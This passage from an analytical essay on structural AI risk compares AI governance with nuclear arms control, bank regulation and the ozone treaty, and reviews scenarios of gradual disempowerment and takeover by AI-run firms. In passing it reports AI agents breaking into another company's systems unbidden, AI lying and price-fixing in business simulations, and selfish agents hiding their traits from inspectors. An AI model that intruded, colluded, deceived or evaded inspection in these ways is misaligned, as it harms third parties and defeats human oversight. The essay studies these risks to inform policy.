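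Patel concludes that "individual acts of corporate courage will not solve the problem". He expects other developers to match today's best models within a year, and one of them to agree to help with surveillance even if the three leading developers refused. This is the one-actor test applied to developers. The harm would still depend on a government's decision to spy on its citizens, so a law that bound the government could prevent it.

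Patel's remedy works best against deliberate harm and does much less about risks that no one chooses, because these can arise without anyone using AI in a forbidden way. A developer that halves its testing time to keep up with a rival hasn't put AI to a destructive use, even if its decision pushes the next developer to hurry as well. Ten hospitals that buy the same model are using it to treat patients. Lawmakers could ban collusion by software, but two petrol stations whose programs each respond to the other's prices are doing something the law has always allowed.

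A ban may also fail where the harm is obvious. Breaking into other people's computers was already a crime in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No person had decided to attack, so the law had nobody to deter. The law could still have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, if the company had expected heavy penalties for what its agents did.

Patel accepts that developers have "a real collective action problem" over safety, but he opposes a general AI regulator because he fears how a government would use it. Officials could ban a model that refuses to spy on citizens by calling it an "autonomy risk." He has reason to worry, because the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic relied on a power that Congress created to keep the Chinese company Huawei's components out of military equipment. Patel admits that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would be safe from such abuse.

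The history of industrialisation also supports broader rules than the ones Patel draws from it. British mill owners in the early nineteenth century employed young children for long hours. If one owner had shortened the hours alone, his costs would have risen above his competitors', and most children in the trade would have worked as long as before. In 1833, Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limits. This changed the conditions under which all the owners competed, without taking over the mills or banning any use of cloth. A race between AI developers seems to need the same kind of remedy.

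Industrialisation is a less reassuring comparison on speed. Parliament had decades to learn what factories did to people. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law.

### Where the nuclear comparison still helps

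Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government can restrict them more easily than data or algorithms. Hatz describes a study of nuclear inspections that argues states could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified some nuclear treaties, provided they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, and a finished model can spread without the chips that trained it.

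Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a model and eight to run one copy of it. A country that can't obtain 100,000 chips can't train the model, but if its spies steal the finished model, it can run a copy on eight. A second atomic bomb, by contrast, needs about as much uranium as the first. Chip controls would still have some effect after a theft, because the country would need 8,000 chips to run a thousand copies at once.

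Whether chip controls reduce structural risk depends on who has to obey them. In Gan's model, a rule that limited all three developers' capability research removed most of the risk, and an authority that could monitor large groups of chips could enforce such a rule much more easily. Existing American controls aim instead to keep the best chips from China. Amodei credits them with much of America's lead in AI and wants to tighten them. A longer lead could let American developers be more careful, as in Armstrong's model, but it doesn't stop them from racing one another.

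Export controls may also provoke the country they target. Thompson argues that as long as China depends on chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, it has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone. If the United States cuts China off, China would lose less by destroying TSMC, and doing so would deny advanced AI to everyone. On this argument, the controls create a security dilemma. Limits on large groups of chips would also do little about pricing agents, since each can run on very few chips.

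The nuclear comparison is more useful for certain capabilities. Testers could check whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and a government could block the model's release if it can. Amodei thinks cars, aeroplanes and drugs are the best guides to regulation at present, but that the most powerful systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He proposes compulsory outside tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers.

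The American government has already restricted some AI models as if they were strategic weapons. According to The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb*, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US persons' access to its Fable and Mythos 5 models after officials raised national-security concerns.

Even a discrete danger can become structural when many developers offer the same ability. If ten developers each have a model that could help make a biological weapon, and nine of them block such requests, an attacker only has to find the tenth. One developer's caution protects almost nobody until all the others are cautious too. Testing every model before release would deal with this if every country required it, but it would be too late for any dangerous model that people had already downloaded. A government could also act outside AI, for example by inspecting laboratories.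 In Smith's example, an angry teenager's agent still needs to find a laboratory to make the virus.

The comparison with the bomb would be much stronger if one developer pulled far ahead. Patel agrees that a single company that could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, should not stay in private hands, but he expects many competitors. If he is wrong, developers would race each other less, but the risk of common-cause failures could grow because far more companies would depend on one developer's model.

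Hatz also defends the comparison, but on the grounds that it can be useful even when the two things are not very alike. Nuclear history gives researchers precise words for strategic problems. It provides warnings about policies that failed, and about others that worked for uranium but wouldn't work for software. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed that states hand over their most dangerous technology to an international body.

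This is a fair account of how researchers use the comparison, but the review can't show that researchers can learn more from nuclear history than from the history of aviation or finance. Hatz selected works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and left out those that discussed the comparison without studying a case in detail. The defence also doesn't help an argument like Thompson's, which predicts what a state will do about AI from what it would do about a bomb, because that prediction is reliable only to the extent that AI resembles a bomb.

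## What do nuclear rivalry, finance and the ozone treaty teach instead?

A nuclear war would most likely begin because of how nuclear-armed governments react to one another, even though each warhead is a separate danger. This is a serious objection to drawing a sharp contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. If the nuclear danger is structural too, the way states have lived with it may be a good guide to AI.

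The nuclear standoff involves a security dilemma. A state that builds missiles to deter an attack can't prove that it won't use them to launch one, so its rival builds more. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that nuclear stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 weapons by 1959.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a faster version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

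Some invented numbers can illustrate what the fear depends on. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its enemy struck first. It would lose 90 if it struck first itself, because the enemy's submarines would survive and fire back. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, it expects to lose 100 × p by waiting, so it should wait unless p is above 90 per cent. If better sensors and software could find most of those submarines, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario, the country would lose only 40 by striking first, and the government would have a reason to attack once p passed 40 per cent. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it would have more to fear as well.

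A standoff between two countries is less structural by the one-actor test than a race among ten AI developers, because either country can do a lot to reduce the danger by itself. If it makes its submarines harder to find, its rival gains less by attacking, so the country has less reason to fear an attack and strike first. But it can't end the danger alone, except by disarming and trusting its rival's goodwill.

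### A radar in New Jersey

On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Nothing exploded at the predicted time. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. The office that normally told them about passing satellites had taken on other work for the crisis.

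The political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines this and many similar incidents to test Perrow's theory of accidents against the record of America's nuclear forces. The Moorestown radar was a safeguard that the military had hurriedly pointed at Cuba because its main warning radars faced north. Sagan agrees with Perrow that extra safeguards can cause accidents by adding interactions. He also argues that backups tend to be less independent than they look, and that they can make people confident enough to run a dangerous system harder. Even without interactions, ten sensors that can each raise an alarm will produce about ten times as many false alarms as one.

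No false alarm has started a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than optimists assume. If there had been 20 serious false alarms, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war would still have been 82 per cent.

AI may now enter this system directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan for a network that uses AI to turn battlefield data into faster decisions, and that would be linked to nuclear command and control. The paper also reviews simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one set, all five models tested showed some escalation, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 newer models found that better reasoning did not solve the problem. These simulations are poor evidence of what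 a general would do with a model's advice. But if both sides in a crisis relied on advice from AI models that lean towards escalation, each would have more reason to fear the other.

### How far the standoff resembles the AI race

The AI race resembles the nuclear standoff much more closely than an AI model resembles a bomb. In both the race and the standoff, careful people can take risks because of what they expect their rivals to do. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in an article that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, give three of the remaining differences: private companies lead in AI, AI is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

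The number of actors matters. The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the nuclear warheads, so the two governments could settle most of the problem between themselves. If two governments reached an agreement on AI, each would still have to control its own companies.

Physical weapons also gave inspectors something to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. With AI, inspectors could count chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want the power to pause AI development, but they concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that tracking chips poses unusual challenges. Factories make millions of chips a year, and they are easy to carry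 and have many civilian and commercial uses. The paper proposes giving every advanced chip a cryptographic identity at the factory and recording each sale.

The difference in speed needs qualification, because the nuclear stockpile grew from 20 bombs to 10,000 in 12 years, doubling about every 16 months. But the strategic problem changed more slowly. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. The last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026, so even the nuclear agreements were temporary.

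Zaidi and Dafoe point to a fourth difference that may matter more than the other three. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, building more adds little strategic value, so it can agree to stop. They see no such point for AI. A better model might always be worth having, so two rivals that agreed on a limit would each still have a reason to exceed it.

### The Baruch Plan

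In 1946, the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. A government committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants, proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed, no state would be far ahead.

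President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the offer, and Baruch changed it. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He also insisted that a survey of Soviet resources come first. The Americans could then have walked away with all their bombs and much more knowledge of the Soviet atomic programme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. It would have had to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

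The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite flaw. It required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish its own violators, so the United States would have disarmed before checking that other countries were complying. The talks failed that December, when the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the final vote.

In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent and refused it for that reason. They conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The case supports this only up to a point, because a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and would not allow foreign inspectors. Many American officials saw little reason to compromise, since they expected to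 keep their monopoly for years. A year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

Wallace's objection holds whatever Stalin wanted, because it concerns the order of the steps. If a treaty froze AI training at today's level and began with inspections of every data centre, the leading country would keep the best models and learn how far behind its rival was. A small developer could see a domestic cap on training in much the same way, because the cap would preserve the market leader's position.

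Inspection can also reveal too much, whatever order the steps are taken in. A scheme thorough enough to rule out a secret bomb programme would also show an enemy which factories to attack. Likewise, an inspector who could tell which model a data centre was training might learn enough to copy or sabotage it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The other proposal relies on threats of sabotage and doesn't ask rivals to hand anything over. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If every government expects this, none gains much by racing. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured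 destruction.

Sabotage could begin with secret operations that spoil a training run and end with missile strikes. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, describes the argument as a forecast that countries will attack one another's data centres and power supplies to stop a race.

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas nobody knows exactly which training run to stop. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, compares the proposal with the usual conditions for successful deterrence. It finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and the credibility of the threats doubtful. The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that a rival's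 progress is hard to watch, and an article from West Point's Modern War Institute warns that governments may not see the critical threshold coming.

Rival projects become harder to watch as their number grows. Suppose spies have a 90 per cent chance of noticing when any one project crosses the line. If two projects cross it, the chance of missing at least one is 19 per cent. If 20 do, it is 88 per cent. MAIM therefore suits a world with a few enormous data centres much better than one in which many companies can train a dangerous model.

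Hendrycks and his co-authors had anticipated part of this criticism, recommending that governments announce in advance what would provoke sabotage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to the critics, restates the underlying point that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so what matters is whether stabilising measures are in place. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about red lines, since governments can draw clearer ones, but a weaker one on observation, because a rival can only look inside the data centres it knows about.

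*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that deterrence of this kind would prevent an AI race, but points out that better security could make the arrangement more dangerous. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, the only threat left would be a missile strike. Developers already have good reasons to improve their security, such as preventing theft, so each could make the arrangement less stable just by protecting itself.

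False alarms are another danger. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. But if agents from one country broke into a rival's data centre by accident, the rival might take it for sabotage and respond within hours. Even if MAIM worked as intended, it would deter governments from racing to superintelligence but would not address shared faults or pricing software.

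### What banks learned in 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2008, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself. This could miss the danger of many banks selling assets at once. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 4.5, and must keep capital of at least 4.5 per cent of its assets. (Capital is the owners' money, which takes the first losses.) If its assets fall in value by 1, it has 3.5 of capital left, enough to support assets of about 78, so it has to sell about 21. That is sensible for one bank, but if every bank does it at once, prices fall further and all of them have to sell again.

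Basel III, a set of international rules agreed in 2010, raised banks' minimum capital from 2 per cent to 4.5 per cent and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent that banks may use up in bad times. A bank that starts with 7 per cent can lose 1 percentage point without having to sell anything. The largest banks must hold more because their failure would hurt more people outside the bank. Since the rules also apply to competitors, a careful bank loses less business by following them. Race models suggest that AI developers need rules with the same effect.

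Stress tests changed too. From 2009, the Federal Reserve tested how the largest American banks would cope with the same imaginary recession, but it still calculated each bank's losses mostly separately. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers and funds what they would do in a market shock, worked out how their actions would affect one another, and then asked them again. It found that some funds had been counting on loans that the banks didn't intend to make.

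AI meets the main condition for a similar exercise, because many companies rely on a few known suppliers. Suppose the leading developer handles half of all AI work and the runner-up handles 30 per cent. A regulator could ask hospitals and banks what they would do if the leader's models were unavailable for three days. Most might say they would switch to the runner-up. Each answer would be reasonable on its own, but the plans would fail together. If the runner-up had a tenth more capacity than it normally uses, it could take on only 3 of the leader's 50 percentage points.

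AI has nothing that works like capital in banking. Money can cover a loss whatever caused it, but a spare model can't undo a misread scan. Regulators can add up banks' holdings because banks report them in a common unit. There is no such unit for AI harms as different as a wrong diagnosis, a rent increase and a break-in. When confidence in banks collapses, a central bank can lend as much as it takes to stop a panic, but nobody can supply trustworthy AI on demand.

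Financial regulation hasn't worked perfectly either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall. A stress test of AI suppliers would also depend on its designers anticipating the kind of failure that occurs.

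### The ozone treaty

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as a case of nations holding off the side effects of a technology. The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases that companies once used in spray cans and refrigerators. The harm was structural. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays, starting with the US ban in 1978, but world production was growing again by the mid-1980s as growth in other uses and other countries offset the cuts.

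The ozone treaty made members stop trading in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 units but loses it 0.5 units in trade for each member that refuses to deal with it. The country is better off outside when the treaty has 15 members but better off joining when it has 25, and its joining makes the next country more likely to join. Poorer countries also had longer to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

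| What helped with CFCs | How far AI is similar |
|---|---|
| A few chemical companies made most of the supply | A few companies make advanced chips and the strongest models, but anyone can copy an open-weight model |
| Other gases could do the same jobs at a bearable cost | Nothing replaces AI in general |
| Members could stop CFCs and products containing them at the border | Governments can stop chips at the border, but AI services cross it over the internet |
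| Air samples showed how much the world was emitting | No single measurement shows the total risk |

Chip supply is the condition AI comes closest to meeting, and the lack of a substitute is the biggest obstacle. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could expect to sell the replacements, so the treaty threatened one of its products rather than its whole business. A developer that stopped selling general-purpose AI would have nothing similar to offer its customers. Some of the practices that cause structural harm do have substitutes. A landlord can use pricing software that has no access to competitors' data, and a hospital can keep a second model that was trained differently. A treaty or law restricting the harmful practices would have a better chance of working than one restricting AI as a whole.

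Substitutes can also cause new problems. Some of the gases that replaced CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce them.

Measurement was important to the ozone treaty. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. They could detect the cheating without entering factories because all the gas ends up in the same atmosphere. Harm from interacting AI systems is harder to detect because it is scattered across hospitals, markets and computer networks, and the companies involved hold most of the records.

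### Using several comparisons at once

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that no single comparison is enough. In his view, AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes, which calls for testing, containment and liability. It resembles the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, which calls for retraining and competition policy. It also resembles earlier waves of computing in how it spreads, so he expects a few companies to dominate the production of AI while almost everyone uses it, with open-source communities as a lasting counterweight. He thinks AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in how fast it spreads, and that treaties like those on arms control may be too slow.

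Makrehchi calls the three views complementary, but they can support opposite decisions. The history of computing is a reason to release open-weight models, because they give hospitals and banks an alternative to the largest suppliers, but the nuclear comparison is a reason not to, because nobody can recall a released model that proves dangerous. The choice should depend on what the model can do. The inability to recall it matters far more than the extra competition if it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but probably matters less if it is only good at reading scans.

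## Could structural risks end in a lasting catastrophe?

A lasting catastrophe is one that nobody can undo. People recover from market crashes, computer outages and years of overpriced petrol, and even the ozone layer is slowly healing. The most extreme lasting catastrophes are human extinction and a future in which people survive but never regain control of their economies and governments. Both would be existential catastrophes, because they would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

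A small permanent loss can eventually exceed a large temporary one. If a slump cuts a country's output by 20 per cent for three years, the total loss is 60 per cent of one year's output. A permanent loss of 1 per cent reaches the same total after 60 years, and the total keeps growing.

A harm is recoverable if people notice it and can still reverse it. A sudden disaster can make reversal impossible at once. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. One country's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one version, software launches the weapons. In another, officials launch them because the software misinformed them. More reliable sensors would help, but both versions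 also depend on governments answering threats with threats. Critch connects this dynamic with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk.

Most writing on lasting structural catastrophe is about slower processes, in which people lose the means to reverse the harm while life still seems to be going well.

### Companies that stop needing people

Critch calls his main story the production web:

- Software companies sell an AI "management assistant" that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
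- The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Eventually they need nothing from any company outside the group. They replace almost all their staff, who receive generous retirement packages.
- Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Lawyers can't show that consumers are worse off, because goods have never been cheaper.
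- People finally realise that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests. By then the companies' sites are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
- The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, until people can't survive.

Critch then changes the details. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries attract the companies and grow rich by loosening their rules, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. The fastest variation takes about two years, and all of them end in extinction.

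Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It also doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course by eliminating slower producers, including human ones. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explained that market roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

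This goes further than the one-actor test, which asks how much of a risk would remain if one participant behaved better. Critch suggests that so much might remain because somebody else takes over the missing role. He adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

Critch wrote the endings of all the variations himself, so they show what he means by a robust process but aren't evidence that real economies contain this one.

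### Would faithful AI managers prevent it?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked Critch how a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would go wrong. Such a company would also automate fully, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as they do, but it would have no reason to use its resources against its shareholders' interests. He argued that AI systems aligned with their owners would foresee the disaster and help people coordinate to avoid it.

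As this objection shows, Critch's story assumes that the companies don't really pursue what their owners want, because their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productivity. So the story doesn't show that companies with well-aligned AI would destroy humanity.

Whether alignment would be enough depends on who owns the companies. Suppose 50 equal groups share a river, and each group owns one factory. A factory earns its owners 10 and causes 100 in damage, split equally among the 50 groups, so each loses 2. A faithful AI manager would run the factory, because its owners gain 8 overall. But with all 50 factories running, each group earns 10 and loses 100. Every group would be better off under a law that closed the factories, and their AI advisers could explain this, draft the law and help check that everyone obeyed it.

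Now suppose one group owns all 50 factories. It earns 500 and suffers 100, so it has no selfish reason to want the law, and a faithful AI adviser might help the group block it. The other 49 groups lose 100 each and earn nothing. Christiano's answer is therefore much stronger for extinction, which even the richest shareholder wants to avoid, than for a future in which a few owners do well and everyone else permanently loses influence.

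### The selection argument

Critch's companies end up with harmful objectives because of how developers happened to train their software. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives a more general reason to expect harmful traits. He argues that natural selection works on any systems that compete and vary, including AI agents. Selfish species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so he expects the most successful agents to have undesirable traits. If these agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

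*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whatever the systems intend. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor counts as selfish if people understand the successor less well.

Biologists usually give three conditions for natural selection, and AI meets each of them to some extent:

- **Variation.** AI agents differ in their models, training and instructions. If most companies used copies of one model, there would be less variation to select from, so monoculture would weaken this argument while it made common-cause failures worse.
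- **Inheritance.** Developers build new models from old ones, and companies copy the software of successful rivals.
- **Unequal success.** Some agents attract more users, and users' choices decide which traits spread.

The last condition is where the argument is most open to attack, because people do most of the choosing. Farmers and hunters turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the tamer ones. Suppose a selfish type of agent would gain 10 per cent more users with each new generation, but inspectors find and remove a share d of those agents first. The type spreads only if

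1.1 × (1 − d) > 1,

so inspectors who catch one in ten can make it die out. If its advantage were 50 per cent, they would have to catch a third.

But inspectors can remove only the selfish agents they detect, so the agents that survive may be those that hide their selfishness best. Buyers may also want the trait. A company might choose a more capable model that nobody fully understands, especially if its rivals already have. This extends Bariach and Law's worry about restraint among agents from fishing boats to generations of models.

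Developers have had some success in removing bad habits, as Anthropic did with the lying and price-fixing in its business simulations. But Anthropic had noticed those habits and controlled the training. Hendrycks makes a good case that competition favours selfish traits, but not that this pressure is stronger than people's efforts to counter it.

### Gradual disempowerment

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) doesn't require selfish agents or a sudden jump in ability. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. David Krueger, who called most existential risk from AI structural, is a co-author of the paper.

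Kulveit and his co-authors start by observing that these three systems serve people fairly well now. This is partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Even the worst governments in history needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to keep them alive.

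Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of America's GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer has earned some too. If AI did the work instead, workers would lose most of that income.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to replace workers with AI because their competitors will. Copying software is also far quicker than training a person, and employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they stop learning how to do it, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

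The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the table, only the 60 per cent share is a real figure.

| | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| AI does most work, and output grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| AI does most work, and output triples | 300 | 10% | 30 |

When output grows tenfold, workers are richer than today but direct much less of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. When output only triples, their income halves. That could become absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, particularly if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. The table leaves out benefits and income from shares, which could make up the difference. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the absolute version as a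 flowchart from widespread AI to unmet needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI has spread, through measures that ensure people can still live.

**Culture.** AI can already write, compose and keep people company. Until now, only people could create ideas and pass them on, which limited how far a culture could drift from what people wanted. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, they may spread ideas that hold attention by exploiting human weaknesses.

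A government that relies on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. If taxes on wages supply 60 per cent of its revenue, a general strike threatens most of its budget, but if they supply only 10 per cent, the government can wait until the strikers give up.

Oil-exporting countries are the closest real-world comparison. Several Gulf monarchies rely largely on oil revenue, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. Political scientists disagree about how much of this oil itself explains. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country with strong institutions can keep them when oil revenue arrives.

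### How each system weakens the others

People who lose influence in one system would normally use another to get it back, for instance by voting for higher taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and his co-authors think this would become steadily harder. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and persuading the public, and the policies they win bring them more money. Governments with AI can shape what citizens believe and do, which makes it harder for them to organise. When people's beliefs change, they vote and shop differently, which changes the state and the economy in turn.

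A small calculation shows how much depends on the strength of these links. Suppose AI directly costs people 1 point of influence in each of the three systems, and each point lost in one system costs them a further c points in each of the other two. The loss L in each system adds up to

L = 1 / (1 − 2c).

If c is 0.3, people lose 2.5 points in each system instead of 1. If c is 0.5 or more, the losses grow without limit in this simple model. Nobody has measured anything like c, so the claim that losses in the three systems would worsen one another until they became permanent is still conjecture.

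### Small harms and a final crisis

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that an existential catastrophe could build up from many smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, until they pass a critical threshold. Kasirzadeh calls this an accumulative existential risk. A decisive existential risk is the risk of one sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. Kasirzadeh argues that Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" leaves out the accumulative kind.

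In her main scenario, AI assistants manipulate people, networks and laboratories become less secure, surveillance spreads, trust declines, economies become unstable and people lose rights. None of these harms ends civilisation on its own, but together they weaken society so much that a crisis it would once have survived leads to collapse.

Suppose a society faces one serious crisis a year and has a 0.1 per cent chance of never recovering from each. Over 50 years, the chance of permanent collapse is about 5 per cent. If accumulated damage doubles the yearly chance every ten years, the total rises to about 27 per cent, although the chance in any one year never exceeds 1.6 per cent. The collapse would still follow a particular crisis, but most of the risk would come from the damage accumulated before it.

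Societies can also learn from crises, as bank regulators did after 2008. If the yearly chance halved every ten years instead of doubling, the total would be about 2 per cent. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends on AI damaging society faster than people repair it. It might, partly because people need to agree on what went wrong before they can repair it, and a loss of trust makes agreement harder.

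A risk can be structural without being accumulative. Critch's flash war, for example, is structural but decisive. Harm can also accumulate without a structural cause. If one government used AI to take away its citizens' rights over 20 years, a change of government might stop it.

### Do people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. All the feedback in their scenarios makes things worse. He thinks they treat technology as the force that drives history and pay too little attention to conflict and organised resistance. He also criticises a model of AI that improves itself without human help, which explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources.

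People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour about a bank starts a run that ruins it. Jedlička argues that expecting very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. He borrows a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

Resistance can be added to the three-system calculation. If each point of influence that people lose in a system provokes them to win back b points, the loss becomes

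L = 1 / (1 − 2c + b).

With c at 0.6, losses grow without limit if nobody resists, but they stop at 5 points if resistance, b, is 0.4. A scenario that leaves out resistance can therefore show unlimited losses when they would actually level off.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and his co-authors, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that the same changes would weaken people's ability to resist, so b would shrink when people needed it most. Jedlička's own list of social forces isn't entirely reassuring either, since people may become attached to AI systems, early choices may be hard to reverse, and conflict over AI could itself do great damage. He concludes that many more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, but doesn't estimate which are likely.

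### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is much quicker than getting hospitals, factories and courts to rely on it. American factories gained little from electric motors until about 40 years after the first public power stations opened, because the factories had to be rebuilt around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI to give ordinary institutions time to adapt.

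If AI spreads steadily over 40 years and a government takes ten to notice a harm and pass a law, the law takes effect when a quarter of the change has happened. If AI spreads in eight years, the law comes two years after the change is complete. So far, the speed has varied a lot between industries. Amodei says AI transformed programming within a few years, but software is unusually easy to change, and hospitals can't change how they work just by installing an update.

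Slow adoption is a good answer to the fast scenarios, such as the two-year version of the production web, but only a partial answer to gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and his co-authors expect even without any sudden advance. The main disagreement is about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect courts, regulators and elections to go on working while AI spreads, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors think AI will remove the reasons why those institutions serve people. The extra time from slow adoption helps only if these institutions keep working well enough to use it.

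### Which steps have people observed?

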